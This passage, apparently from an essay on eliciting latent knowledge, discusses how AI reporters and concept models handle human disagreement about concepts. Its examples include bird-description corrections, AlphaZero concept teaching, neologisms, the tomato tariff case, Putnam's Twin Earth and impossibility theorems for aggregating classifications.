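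### When users correct the model

A concept bottleneck model bases its answer on the concepts it predicts, so a user can correct a concept and get a new answer. Developers usually assume that the user is certain and right. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption. They asked 89 people recruited online to each describe two photographs of birds using 28 characteristics, such as wing colour and beak shape. People could divide their confidence between options, for example 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one.

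The researchers then fed these descriptions into trained models as if the participants had been correcting the models. The models had to choose among 200 species. Some corrections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and others did the opposite, even when the researchers used a nearly ideal method to pick which characteristic to correct next. Models trained on graded labels handled the corrections better than models trained only on yes-or-no labels, but still not well. The photographs were harder than usual because about half were ones the models consistently got wrong. Participants never saw a model respond, so the experiment doesn't show how people use these models.

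The study is mainly about uncertainty, but its data probably contain disagreements about concepts too. If a branch hides a bird's tail, nobody can be sure of the tail's shape. But participants rarely chose the colour "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it was appropriate. They may not have known the word, or may have considered buff a kind of brown. Someone who divides her confidence equally between buff and brown could be unsure what colour she is seeing or what to call it, and her answer would be the same in both cases.

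In an older set of labels for the same kind of photographs, people had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to convert these words into numbers for the models, and the number they chose for "probably" sometimes changed the models' accuracy dramatically.

With these older labels, corrections worked markedly better when the researchers pooled many people's answers than when they used one person's. This result may not support using an average concept as the target for a reporter, because we can't tell how much of the improvement came from averaging people's concepts. The researchers pooled the answers by species, so every photograph of a species got the same description. Such a description contains details that one photograph may not show, and it strongly hints at the species, which the model is supposed to work out.

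Corrections can do harm even when the user has no doubts. Suppose a model predicts whether the diamond is secure in Alice's sense, and uses the answer to predict whether the thief has left the building. The thief is still inside, and the model correctly predicts "secure" and "not left". Bob, who knows where the thief is, changes "secure" to "not secure". The model then wrongly predicts that the thief has left.

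Specialists may avoid some of these problems because they know the vocabulary, but this study can't show whether they do. Collins and colleagues mention radiologists as possible users, but in their X-ray experiment they simulated the uncertainty and recruited no radiologists. A good comparison would ask birdwatchers and novices to describe the birds in the same photographs unaided, then give both groups the same explanations. If the birdwatchers' corrections worked better, the researchers could check whether the birdwatchers had seen more or had only used the words as the model's labellers did.

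### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a model's concepts instead of having them translated into their own. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters.

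They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ those after *t* moves of an inferior one. A concept is a direction *v* in the activations, with as few large weights as possible, such that

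*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step.

Roughly, *v* stands for something that the better plan has more of throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many candidates, some of them already familiar to people or useful in only one position. The researchers tested whether each concept was teachable by trying to teach it to another network:

1. They collected positions that illustrate the concept, meaning that the inequality holds there too.
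2. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions.
3. They trained the student to copy the final version's choices in some of the positions.
4. They tested it on the others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check that the rest were new, the researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both stages.

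"Teachable" here means that a less trained version of the same network can learn the concept, which doesn't guarantee that a person can. "New" means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than people's games. A grandmaster may already know a "new" plan but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, different from the others', then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each round had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were.

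| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small to be consistent with their own counts. Even if the gains and losses were as similar in size as possible, the usual formula gives about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still reasonable evidence of improvement, though nearly half of the gain came from one grandmaster.

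It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The network students had a comparison group that studied random positions, but the grandmasters had none. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might start to look for stranger moves without learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who already look for such moves. They could test it by having some grandmasters study solutions unrelated to the concepts in the final puzzles.

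Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. With four participants, it can show that experts are able to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many. It also didn't test whether weaker players could learn any of them.

A correct move also doesn't prove that a player has AlphaZero's concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later let White sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Yet Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be obvious what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same concept. A player who had learned a different idea could still have found both moves. The grandmasters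 called some of the ideas "clever" and "very interesting" and could use them to some extent, but the experiment could not test whether they would apply the concept to the same positions as AlphaZero does.

Some chess networks encode human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, though the deeper layers may just drop information that the network no longer needs to choose a move. In either case, a reporter for such a network would answer questions about familiar concepts better by reading the early layers.

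### New words for people and models

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts without names for them, which makes the concepts hard to discuss. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for model concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach a model. They compare this to how chess players talk about forks and pins instead of describing the pieces each time.

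The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers write requests that contain the new word, pair a preferred response with a rejected one, and adjust only the new word's embedding until the model favours the preferred responses. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before if nobody uses the word.

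They tried three words on Gemma, a small Google model:

- A word for length replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the requirement with the ordinary word in their tests, but did so much more often with the new one.
- A word for variety helped Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma chose 5 and 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses. Random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. The new word greatly improved Gemma's chances.
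- A word for Gemma's own idea of a good answer came from pairs of answers that Gemma had rated high and low. Requests for "extremely good" answers with the new word produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good".

When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The refusal is informative because Gemma's lowest ratings often went to refusals. A person who asked for a bad recipe would more likely expect soggy biscuits.

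No users took part in these experiments, so they show that a new word can control a model, but not that people come to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words don't guarantee a true account of what a model represents, and they count a word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it. The variety word, which they present as a human concept, also gets its meaning from another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote a series of different answers to each request. The training favoured each answer over the one before it.

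*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asks models what their new words mean. The researchers used open-ended questions, such as asking a model to plan an answer of the new kind, and had Gemini summarise the replies. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the summary correctly described that behaviour, though some questions produced nothing useful for some words. New words also worked better than a few examples in the prompt for combining several concepts, such as short answers that contain numbers. But one synonym that emerged for a word meaning "in one sentence" was "lack", which few people would have guessed.

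One advantage of a new word is that people can tell they don't know what it means, whereas they rarely notice when others use a familiar word differently. If the toxicologists had used an unfamiliar term instead of "hazard," the judge in the coffee case might have asked what it meant.

The word still needs a meaning, however. If developers train the reporter to use it according to Alice's labels, it is her concept under another name. If they train the reporter on the model's own judgements, Alice and Bob both have to learn the word from examples, and they may learn different meanings. Suppose the examples show that the word applies in states 1 and 2 but not in states 5 and 6. Alice and Bob can each conclude that it means what they already call "secure". They would discover the difference only if the examples included the thief who is still inside the building or the courier outside it.

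New words therefore add another community of speakers, made up of one model and whoever has learned its vocabulary. This may be worthwhile for a small group of specialists who work with the same model every day, as the grandmasters might. It is less worthwhile for someone who asks a single question, because she will still want to know whether the diamond is secure in her sense. Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that ordinary descriptions are enough by saying it would be tedious to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. That argument is weaker for a rare and disputed case like this one, where "in a thief's pocket, inside the building" takes only seven words that both Alice and Bob already understand.

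### Repairing a mismatch during a conversation

People who work together often discover in conversation that they mean different things, and resolve the difference. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) propose that AI systems should support the same process. In their main example, a person asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text.

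They describe each side's interpretation as a frame, which includes the attributes that matter, their preferred values, how they depend on one another, and which should take priority. In the poster example, the AI's frame lacks the attribute "amount of text". Either side can then make a move to find or repair the difference. A person might add information about the situation ("This will be viewed from across a school hallway"), suggest another way of thinking about the task (a children's museum rather than a birthday party), or change the frame directly by putting readability before novelty. The other side responds, both check the result, and they stop once no remaining difference matters for the task.

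Subramonyam and colleagues haven't tested the framework with users. They apply it to problems that earlier studies reported, such as a quiz-writing system that had trouble identifying what to focus on in a textbook passage. In their version, the system would show the teacher which attributes it uses to judge importance, such as how often a name occurs. The teacher could remove that attribute and give more weight to causes. They present this as an illustration and say that a difference in concepts may not have caused the original problem. *Constituting What Counts* proposes a more rigid arrangement, in which people decide which lasting things there are, such as diamonds and vaults, and the machine infers the events that involve them. This arrangement wouldn't help the guard and the insurer, who disagree about where the vault ends.

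The simple, one-way corrections that Collins and colleagues simulated change the model's answer in one case but not its concept, so the user would have to make the same correction next time. A conversation could go further. If Bob asks whether a diamond in a thief's pocket counts as secure while the thief is still inside, a truthful answer immediately reveals the difference from Alice's concept.

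But the answer also has to be truthful. Subramonyam and colleagues say that the frame a system displays need not match what the model represents internally. A reporter could display Bob's definition of "secure", accept all his changes to it, and still answer by simulating what he would believe after watching the footage. If the footage were misleading, Bob would be wrong about the diamond even though he was satisfied with the conversation. Developers would have to test the revised concept on cases where they know what happened and the footage is misleading.

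Repair also can't start until there is some sign of a misunderstanding. The person who asked for the poster gets that sign from seeing the cartoons, but Bob can't see the diamond. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that a system could start the repair itself when it detects conflicting evidence about what a user means. A reporter would then have to recognise, before it answers, that people disagree about whether the diamond counts as "secure" where it is.

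## Rules for choosing or combining concepts

Even when a reporter recognises that people disagree about a word, it has to answer, so developers must decide whose concept it should use. They can test possible rules on a case where everyone agrees about the facts and something important depends on the classification. The US Supreme Court decided such a case in 1893, when it ruled on whether a tomato is a vegetable.

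### A tomato at the port of New York

In 1886, John Nix and his fellow importers brought tomatoes to New York from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10% duty on vegetables and let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, who collected duties at the port, charged the 10%. The importers paid under protest and sued him to get the money back.

Justice Horace Gray's opinion, which Cabinet magazine reprinted in 2006 as *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!*, summarises the trial. Nix's lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" and "vegetable", then asked two men who had sold both for 30 years whether the words had a special meaning in the trade. Neither thought so, though one added that the trade called something a fruit only if it contained seeds. Hedden's lawyer read out the definitions of "pea", "eggplant", "cucumber", "squash" and "pepper", presumably because people call these vegetables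 even though they contain seeds.

Gray accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruits, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But in ordinary speech all of these are vegetables, which people grow in kitchen gardens and eat with the main part of dinner, not for dessert. Nobody had shown that the trade used "fruit" and "vegetables" in a special way, so Gray gave the words their ordinary meaning, and Hedden did not have to return the money.

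More facts about tomatoes would not have settled the dispute over whether they are vegetables. A predictor might represent a tomato's seeds, the kitchen garden where it grew and the dinner menu it appeared on, but the reporter would still need a concept of "vegetable" to classify it. Let *cᵢ* be the function that maps the predictor's internal state *z* to person *i*'s concepts. Even if developers learned this function for everyone who matters, they would need a rule for choosing one *cᵢ* or combining several.

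### The asker's own concepts

The simplest rule is to answer person *i* using *cᵢ*(*z*). The reporter would then tell a cook that a tomato is a vegetable, and tell a botanist who takes "vegetable" to exclude fruit that it isn't.

The argument for this rule is that people ask questions to find something out, and they mean the words in their own sense. An answer that is true only in someone else's sense answers a different question. A reporter that has learned the asker's concept correctly never misleads the asker.

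Sometimes the asker has no settled concept for the reporter to learn. Hampton's *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* gives "vegetable" as a classic example of a concept without a clear boundary. If an asker calls tomatoes vegetables on some days but not on others, the reporter can only say that tomatoes are a borderline case for her.

A more serious problem arises when the answer binds other people. Nix would owe nothing on his tomatoes if he asked the question, because he counts them as fruit, but 10% if Hedden asked, because Hedden counts them as vegetables. The tax would depend on who asked, and importers would have a good reason to adopt the botanical definition. People also pass on answers that bind nobody. If Alice asks whether the diamond is secure and tells Bob that the reporter said yes, Bob will misunderstand her.

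A defender of the rule can reply that a reporter provides information and has no authority to set taxes. Nix can also ask whether customs officers will treat his tomatoes as vegetables, and the reporter can answer that truthfully too. This reply works for Nix, because someone else decides what the Act means, but it doesn't help the judge who has to decide. If the judge asked the reporter, it would answer using his own concept, and he might mistake that for the concept everybody uses.

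### Deference to experts

Under a second rule, developers choose a group of experts for each subject, and the reporter uses those experts' concept no matter who is asking. The best argument for this rule is that people often want the experts' concept themselves.

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other speakers of his language who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, someone who wears a gold ring usually wants it to be gold and not just look like gold, but she can leave the testing to a jeweller.

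Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a person on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what they drank. Putnam argued that they still meant different things by "water", because each meant whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around him, even though chemists had yet to discover what that was.

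Tyler Burge (1979), in "Individualism and the Mental", extended the argument to words whose meaning depends on convention. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. As *Foundations of Mind*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essays, describes the case, the doctor explains that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, and the man gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong. If the same man lived in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, he would have no beliefs about arthritis at all, although nothing inside him would be different, according to the excerpt of Burge's paper in MIT's course materials. McKinsey questions whether this shows, as many philosophers think, that the contents of our beliefs depend on the people around us.

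Developers don't need to settle that question to learn from the patient. If they trained a reporter on his labels, it would tell him that he has arthritis in his thigh, and he might ask for the wrong treatment. His reaction to the doctor also suggests a test. Developers could tell a user how experts classify a case and see whether she withdraws her answer or says she meant something else. The patient withdraws his answer, whereas a cook who learns that tomatoes are botanically fruit will probably go on calling them vegetables. The test isn't perfect, since some people defer to experts out of politeness.

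It is unclear which experts should decide about tomatoes. Botanists would call them fruit, while chefs would presumably call them vegetables, as Hedden did. The two witnesses were experts on selling fruit and vegetables, and they knew of no special meaning that would settle the matter. The same problem arises with the Chicago tree experts, who grouped the Siberian elm with other elms or with the weeds depending on their jobs.

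Defenders of relying on experts can reply that a question's purpose determines which experts to rely on. Justice Gray did something similar in *Nix v. Hedden* when he looked first for a special meaning in commerce and turned to the ordinary meaning after finding none. This works when a question has a clear purpose, such as identifying a plant for a herbarium. But if a tariff could serve either to raise money or to protect farmers, neither botanists nor greengrocers have special expertise in which purpose should count.

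### Two senses of "water"

Even when only one science is relevant, people may not always want to defer to it. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) gave people Putnam's story about water and similar stories about gold and tigers. Each participant read about something that had a different inner nature from the real thing and either looked just like it or looked different too. They then chose one of three statements: that it belongs to the kind, that it doesn't, or that it does in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, doesn't. Of 600 participants, 391 passed the comprehension checks. Those of the 391 who had read about a lookalike answered as follows.

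| Kind | Belongs | Doesn't belong | Belongs in one sense only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Only a quarter of participants gave the answer about water that most philosophers had assumed. Participants didn't choose the third statement just because it sounded balanced, since 81% said the liquid simply wasn't water when it also looked different from water.

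The setting also affected people's answers. In another experiment, 456 people read one of the three lookalike stories, some with a setting and some without. For water, the setting was either a university that had to give its students water for a practical exam or a town that required approval to fill home pools with water. Across the three stories, people were more willing to say that the lookalike belonged to the kind when the rule was a town's than when it was a university's. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern with genetically modified salmon, both among people recruited online and among 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

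In an experiment by Machery and Seppälä (2011), some people agreed both that tomatoes are vegetables in a sense and that in a sense they are not really vegetables. A reporter that always used the botanist's concept would be right about one of these people's two senses and wrong about the other.

Tobia and colleagues discuss other explanations. People might be using the word "water" loosely, as when they call a toy duck a duck. Or they might have a single concept that gives more weight to chemistry in a laboratory and more to appearance in a town. In the version of the study that let people rate the two senses separately, average agreement was only 4.7 and 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the evidence for two distinct senses is moderate. But a reporter has a problem under any of these explanations, because the answer people accept changes with the setting while the liquid stays the same.

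The most plausible reply is that the reporter should first use the setting to choose the sense of a word, and defer to experts only within that sense. A student in the exam wants the chemist's answer, but a resident filling a pool doesn't need it. This fits Putnam's view that some words, such as "chair", involve no division of linguistic labour. *Water is not H2O* raises a further doubt about whether ordinary kinds correspond to scientific ones at all, as Putnam's followers often assume they do.

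This reply makes deference part of the first rule. Someone whose concept of an elm is "whatever botanists call an elm" gets the botanist's answer because that answer follows from her own concept. If she doesn't want to defer, Putnam and Burge's argument gives developers no reason to overrule her.

### The majority's concepts

Under majority rule, the reporter gives the answer that more than half of some population would give if they knew all the facts. If 70% of the likely users call tomatoes vegetables, answering "yes" to "Is a tomato a vegetable?" misleads 30% and answering "no" misleads 70%. For any single question, no other rule that gives everyone the same answer misleads fewer people. Majority usage is also public, so an importer can find out what a word means before shipping goods.

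The court's decision comes closest to this rule. Gray appealed to the common language of the people, "whether sellers or consumers of provisions", but he didn't count how many people used the words that way. American courts take judicial notice of ordinary meanings, so judges rely on their own knowledge of the language, using dictionaries to jog their memory. Gray was very likely right about tomatoes, but relying on one's own knowledge is risky in less familiar cases, because people whose usage is in the minority seldom realise it.

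Developers would have to conduct a survey and choose whom to include. The reporter's answers would depend on which population it serves, for example New Yorkers of 1893 or Berinmo speakers today.

A survey may also produce answers that don't fit together. Suppose three people classify a tomato, a cucumber and a melon. The first, a cook, puts the tomato with the cucumber because both go in a salad, and leaves the melon for dessert. The second classifies by plant family and puts the cucumber with the melon, since the tomato is a nightshade. The third classifies by fruit structure and puts all three together.

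| | Tomato with cucumber | Cucumber with melon | Tomato with melon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Yes | No | No |
| By plant family | No | Yes | No |
| By structure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the tomato and the cucumber are the same kind of thing, and so are the cucumber and the melon, then the tomato and the melon must be too. The majority accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, so no classification fits all three of its verdicts, even though each of the three people is consistent.

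### What the theorems allow

A cleverer way of counting might seem to solve the problem. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein (1986), in *Aggregation of Equivalence Relations*, proved that there are few options. They considered every way in which a finite number of people might classify three or more things, and asked which pooling rules always produce a consistent classification and also satisfy two conditions:

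- Independence: whether the pooled classification puts two things together depends only on which people put those two things together.
- Unanimity: if everyone puts two things together, so does the pooled classification, and if everyone separates them, it separates them too.

The only such rules pick a fixed group of people and put two things together exactly when every member of that group does.

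In the proof, call a set of people "winning" if their agreement is enough to put two things together, even when everyone else disagrees. Let *C* and *D* be winning sets. Suppose that exactly the members of *C* put the tomato with the cucumber, exactly the members of *D* put the cucumber with the melon, and only people in both sets put the tomato with the melon. The pooled classification must make the first two pairings, so it must also make the third. The people in both *C* and *D* are therefore a winning set too. Repeatedly taking the overlap of winning sets leads to a smallest one, which is the fixed group. It can't be empty, because then the pooled classification would put together things that everyone separates. Majorities can't all be winning sets, because among three people each pair is a majority and no one belongs to all three pairs.

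If the fixed group is a single person, that person is in effect a dictator. If it contains everyone, the result is the common refinement, which for these three people puts the tomato, the cucumber and the melon in separate categories. Intermediate rules take the common refinement of the concepts of a few people, such as a panel of botanists. The theorem provides no basis for choosing those people.

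Developers could drop independence and look for the classification that disagrees with people on the fewest pairs in total. In the example, the cook's classification, the one by plant family and the one by structure tie with four disagreements each, and the other two have five and six. So this method narrows the choice to the three people's own classifications but doesn't settle their dispute.

Majority voting on which things belong together always produces consistent categories if everyone uses the same hierarchy, such as robins within birds within animals, and people differ only in how finely they divide it. If one majority groups *a* with *b* and another groups *b* with *c*, one of those pairs is joined at the same level of the hierarchy as the other or higher. Everyone who groups that pair also groups all three things, so a majority puts *a* with *c*. Folk classifications of plants and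 animals come fairly close to this condition, so majority voting should be reasonably safe for them. It is much less safe for containers, colours or weeds, where people's categories partly overlap instead of nesting.

A single yes-or-no concept also avoids the inconsistency, because the word "vegetable" could consistently apply to any set of things. The inconsistency returns when answers to different questions constrain each other. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997) studied this in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, where the members of a group disagree about which of them belong to a smaller group, J. Suppose there are three members, and each thinks a different one of them is the only J. A majority then rejects each candidate, although all three agree that somebody is a J.

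Kasher and Rubinstein showed that different requirements lead to very different rules:

- Suppose the rule must respect unanimous views, treat members alike, decide each case from views about that person, and never count extra support against anyone. Suppose also that if anyone calls himself a J, someone must be one, and if anyone denies being one, someone must not be. Then each person decides for himself.
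- If everyone thinks there is at least one J and at least one person who isn't, and the result must respect this too, then unanimity and independence lead to a dictator.
- If the views are about who belongs together, the result is a fixed group whose members must all agree, as in the theorem about classifications.

The first result gives the asker's rule some support for concepts that apply to people, since whether a deaf person counts as ill might reasonably depend on her own view. This reason doesn't extend to objects, which have no views about how they are classified. An importer who owns a tomato shouldn't get to decide whether it is a vegetable.

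Daniele Porello and Ulle Endriss applied similar methods to whole ontologies in *Ontology Merging as Social Choice* (2011). In their setting, an ontology is a set of formal statements, such as "every tomato is a fruit", and several people's ontologies have to be merged into one. Majority voting on each statement can fail here even if every ontology is consistent. For example, suppose three greengrocers vote on these statements:

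| Statement | First | Second | Third | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes are fruit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tomatoes are vegetables | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing is both a fruit and a vegetable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Porello and Endriss found that some desirable properties of a merging procedure are incompatible, and analysed several procedures that lack one or another of them. One procedure accepts statements in order of popularity, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. With the greengrocers, all three statements are equally popular, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether a tomato counts as a vegetable.

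They also distinguish between denying a statement and leaving it out, which earlier work on voting over statements mostly did not do. Developers should make the same distinction, because a labeller who has never considered whether rhubarb is a fruit hasn't denied that it is one.

### Only the distinctions everyone shares

The reporter could instead favor no one's concepts. In the strict version of this rule, it uses only the common coarsening, so it never draws a boundary that anyone rejects. This loses a lot of information, including some distinctions that everyone accepts. A cook groups tomatoes with carrots, and a botanist groups them with cherries, so the common coarsening puts all three in one category. The reporter can then no longer use "vegetable" and "fruit" to tell a user whether she has bought carrots or cherries, even though the cook and the botanist both separate them.

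A milder version works better. The reporter answers yes if everyone would say yes, no if everyone would say no, and otherwise says that people disagree. It says that carrots are vegetables, that cherries are not, and that people disagree about tomatoes. The third answer adds a distinction that neither the cook nor the botanist draws, but both can understand it.

The argument for this version is that its yes and no answers are true under everyone's concepts. It also fits narrow elicitation, which sets aside questions without an unambiguous answer. If the reporter adds a description in shared terms, such as "tomatoes contain seeds, and people eat them with the main course", the user may be able to answer the original question herself.

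If the reporter answers only when everyone agrees, it will answer fewer questions as the number of people grows. If each person independently has a 5% chance of dissenting from the usual answer in a given case, twenty people will all give that answer only 36% of the time. A single eccentric labeller could also prevent the reporter from answering any question she chose.

A reporter that says only that people disagree can still favor one side. Hedden has to either collect the duty or admit the tomatoes duty-free. If the law taxes only what is definitely a vegetable, "people disagree" has the same effect as "no", and Nix owes no duty. The answer can also mislead. A guard who hears that people disagree about whether the diamond in the vault is secure may think they disagree about where it is, so the reporter has to make clear that they disagree only about the word "secure".

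### Separate answers, marked by whose concept they use

Under the last of the basic rules, the reporter gives one answer if all the relevant concepts agree. Otherwise it gives each answer and says whose concept that answer uses. Asked whether a tomato is a vegetable, it might reply, "Yes in ordinary speech and for the tariff, but botanists classify it as a fruit."

Reporting who would give which answer preserves every distinction that the majority rule discards, and it doesn't force anyone to accept someone else's concept. It is also less unwieldy than the common refinement suggests. Ten yes-or-no concepts can divide the world into as many as 1,024 groups, but each case has only two possible answers, and the reporter only has to say who would give each one. When people almost never disagree, as is probably true of chairs, the reporter will rarely need more than one word.

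Labeling answers by who uses each concept can confuse users. A user who has never noticed that people use "vegetable" differently won't know which answer is meant for her, and people may understand the label "ordinary speech" differently too. It would often be clearer to say how the concepts differ: "Yes, if you go by how people eat it, and no, if you go by its seeds." The reporter could first give the answer that fits the asker's own concept, and add another only if it would change what she or someone affected would do.

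Answers marked with the concept they use can inform a decision, but a person still has to make it. Gray correctly labelled both the botanical and the ordinary answer in his opinion, and he still had to say which one the Act required. When an answer binds people with different concepts, somebody has to choose which concept applies and announce it in advance.

### Learning from labellers who disagree

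To give separate answers, a reporter needs a model of each person or group. Machine-learning researchers have built models that keep labellers' disagreements instead of averaging them. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a network with shared layers and a separate output for each labeller. Across seven tasks, it predicted the majority's labels at least as well as a network trained only on majority labels.

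In *Jury Learning*, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022) trained a model on social media comments that thousands of people had rated for toxicity. The model predicts how any one of these people would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the system specifies a jury, for example by gender, race or political views. The system draws people who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and combines the ratings into a verdict. When content moderators chose their own juries, the verdict changed for 14% of comments.

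Jury learning makes the choice of concepts explicit, which is an advantage over letting a hidden majority decide. But it leaves that choice to whoever selects the jury, so an importer would pick botanists if their classifications favored the importer. Because the system combines ratings case by case, its answers to linked questions can also be inconsistent, as with any other vote.

Recent methods need less data about each person. In *LeWiDi-2025*, a shared task on learning with disagreements, competitors predicted both the spread of labels and the answers of individual labellers on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The winning system, which Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of a person's earlier labels and used it to predict the next. These examples were crucial to the system's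 performance. A reporter could probably learn a new user's concept of "vegetable" in a similar way, from the user's labels for a few dozen foods.

However, these systems model labels, which can differ even between people who share the same concepts. Suppose two people mark a comment containing a coded insult as harmless. One doesn't recognise the code. The other does, but she doesn't count mild insults as toxic. His label comes from a mistaken belief about the comment and hers from a narrower concept of toxicity, but a model of their labels treats them alike.

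A model that predicts how Bob would label some footage, given only the footage, is a human simulator for Bob. If a jury combined twelve such models, each simulating a different person, a false picture in front of the camera would lead all twelve to give the wrong label. To train a reporter that learns people's concepts instead, developers would have to collect labels from people who know all the facts, connect the model to the predictor's internal state, and test it where the footage misleads.

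*VariErr NLI* (2024) at least separates disagreement from error. Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked four people to label 500 pairs of sentences and explain their labels. The same people later judged whether each explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. The researchers treated a label as a mistake if the person who gave it no longer accepted her own reasons, and as a genuine difference if she stood by them. Such a difference could still be one of beliefs rather than concepts, but developers can use the explanations to check.

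Durstewitz and Buehler try to measure concepts more directly, through what people write about a word. In a follow-up paper, Durstewitz extended their method to compare a group with the wider public. He measures how far the public's responses are from one another, then how far the group's responses are from the public's, and tests whether the second distance is larger than chance would produce. He suggests using this to find out whether judges understand "justice" or "punishment" differently from the people they govern. Developers could use the method to find which words need separate answers, but it compares associations, so they would still have to ask people about cases.

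### Delegating the choice to someone wiser

People might also leave the choice of concept to someone with better judgement. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for defining an AI's goals. In their plan for the hard questions, a person trusts a later version of herself, who trusts a still later one, and so on. She may also pick somebody else, for example if she is about to die or thinks the other person would choose more wisely. The AI then acts on its prediction of what the last of these delegates would want.

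The paper doesn't offer this approach as a theory of what words mean, but it has clear advantages for its intended purpose. The person only has to judge whom to trust, so nobody needs to decide today whether some alien form of life has moral value. The paper acknowledges that small errors at each step could add up, but notes that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that change who they will become.

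For the tomato, delegation mostly replaces a disagreement about concepts with a disagreement about delegates. Nix would trust a botanist and Hedden a customs lawyer, whose answers would be opposite. If Nix and Hedden had to agree on one delegate, they would need a rule for choosing her. Christiano and colleagues face a version of this problem even with a single person, because the future is uncertain, so each step selects a range of possible delegates and someone has to combine their opinions. They think the questions this raises are resolvable but not straightforward.

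The delegate also needs her own rule for choosing between concepts. The Supreme Court was a delegate of sorts, since the Tariff Act left others to interpret "vegetable", and Gray still had to choose between the botanical, commercial and ordinary meanings. Wisdom helps a delegate understand the consequences of each choice, but it doesn't make the meaning she chooses the one Nix had in mind when he asked.

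Using the concepts of a wiser version of the asker may not help either. If Nix studied botany for ten years, he might come to use "vegetable" differently, and his later answer would be true in a sense he doesn't have now. If he would accept the correction today, as the arthritis patient did, the later answer is the one he wants. Otherwise, it answers a different question from the one he is asking now.

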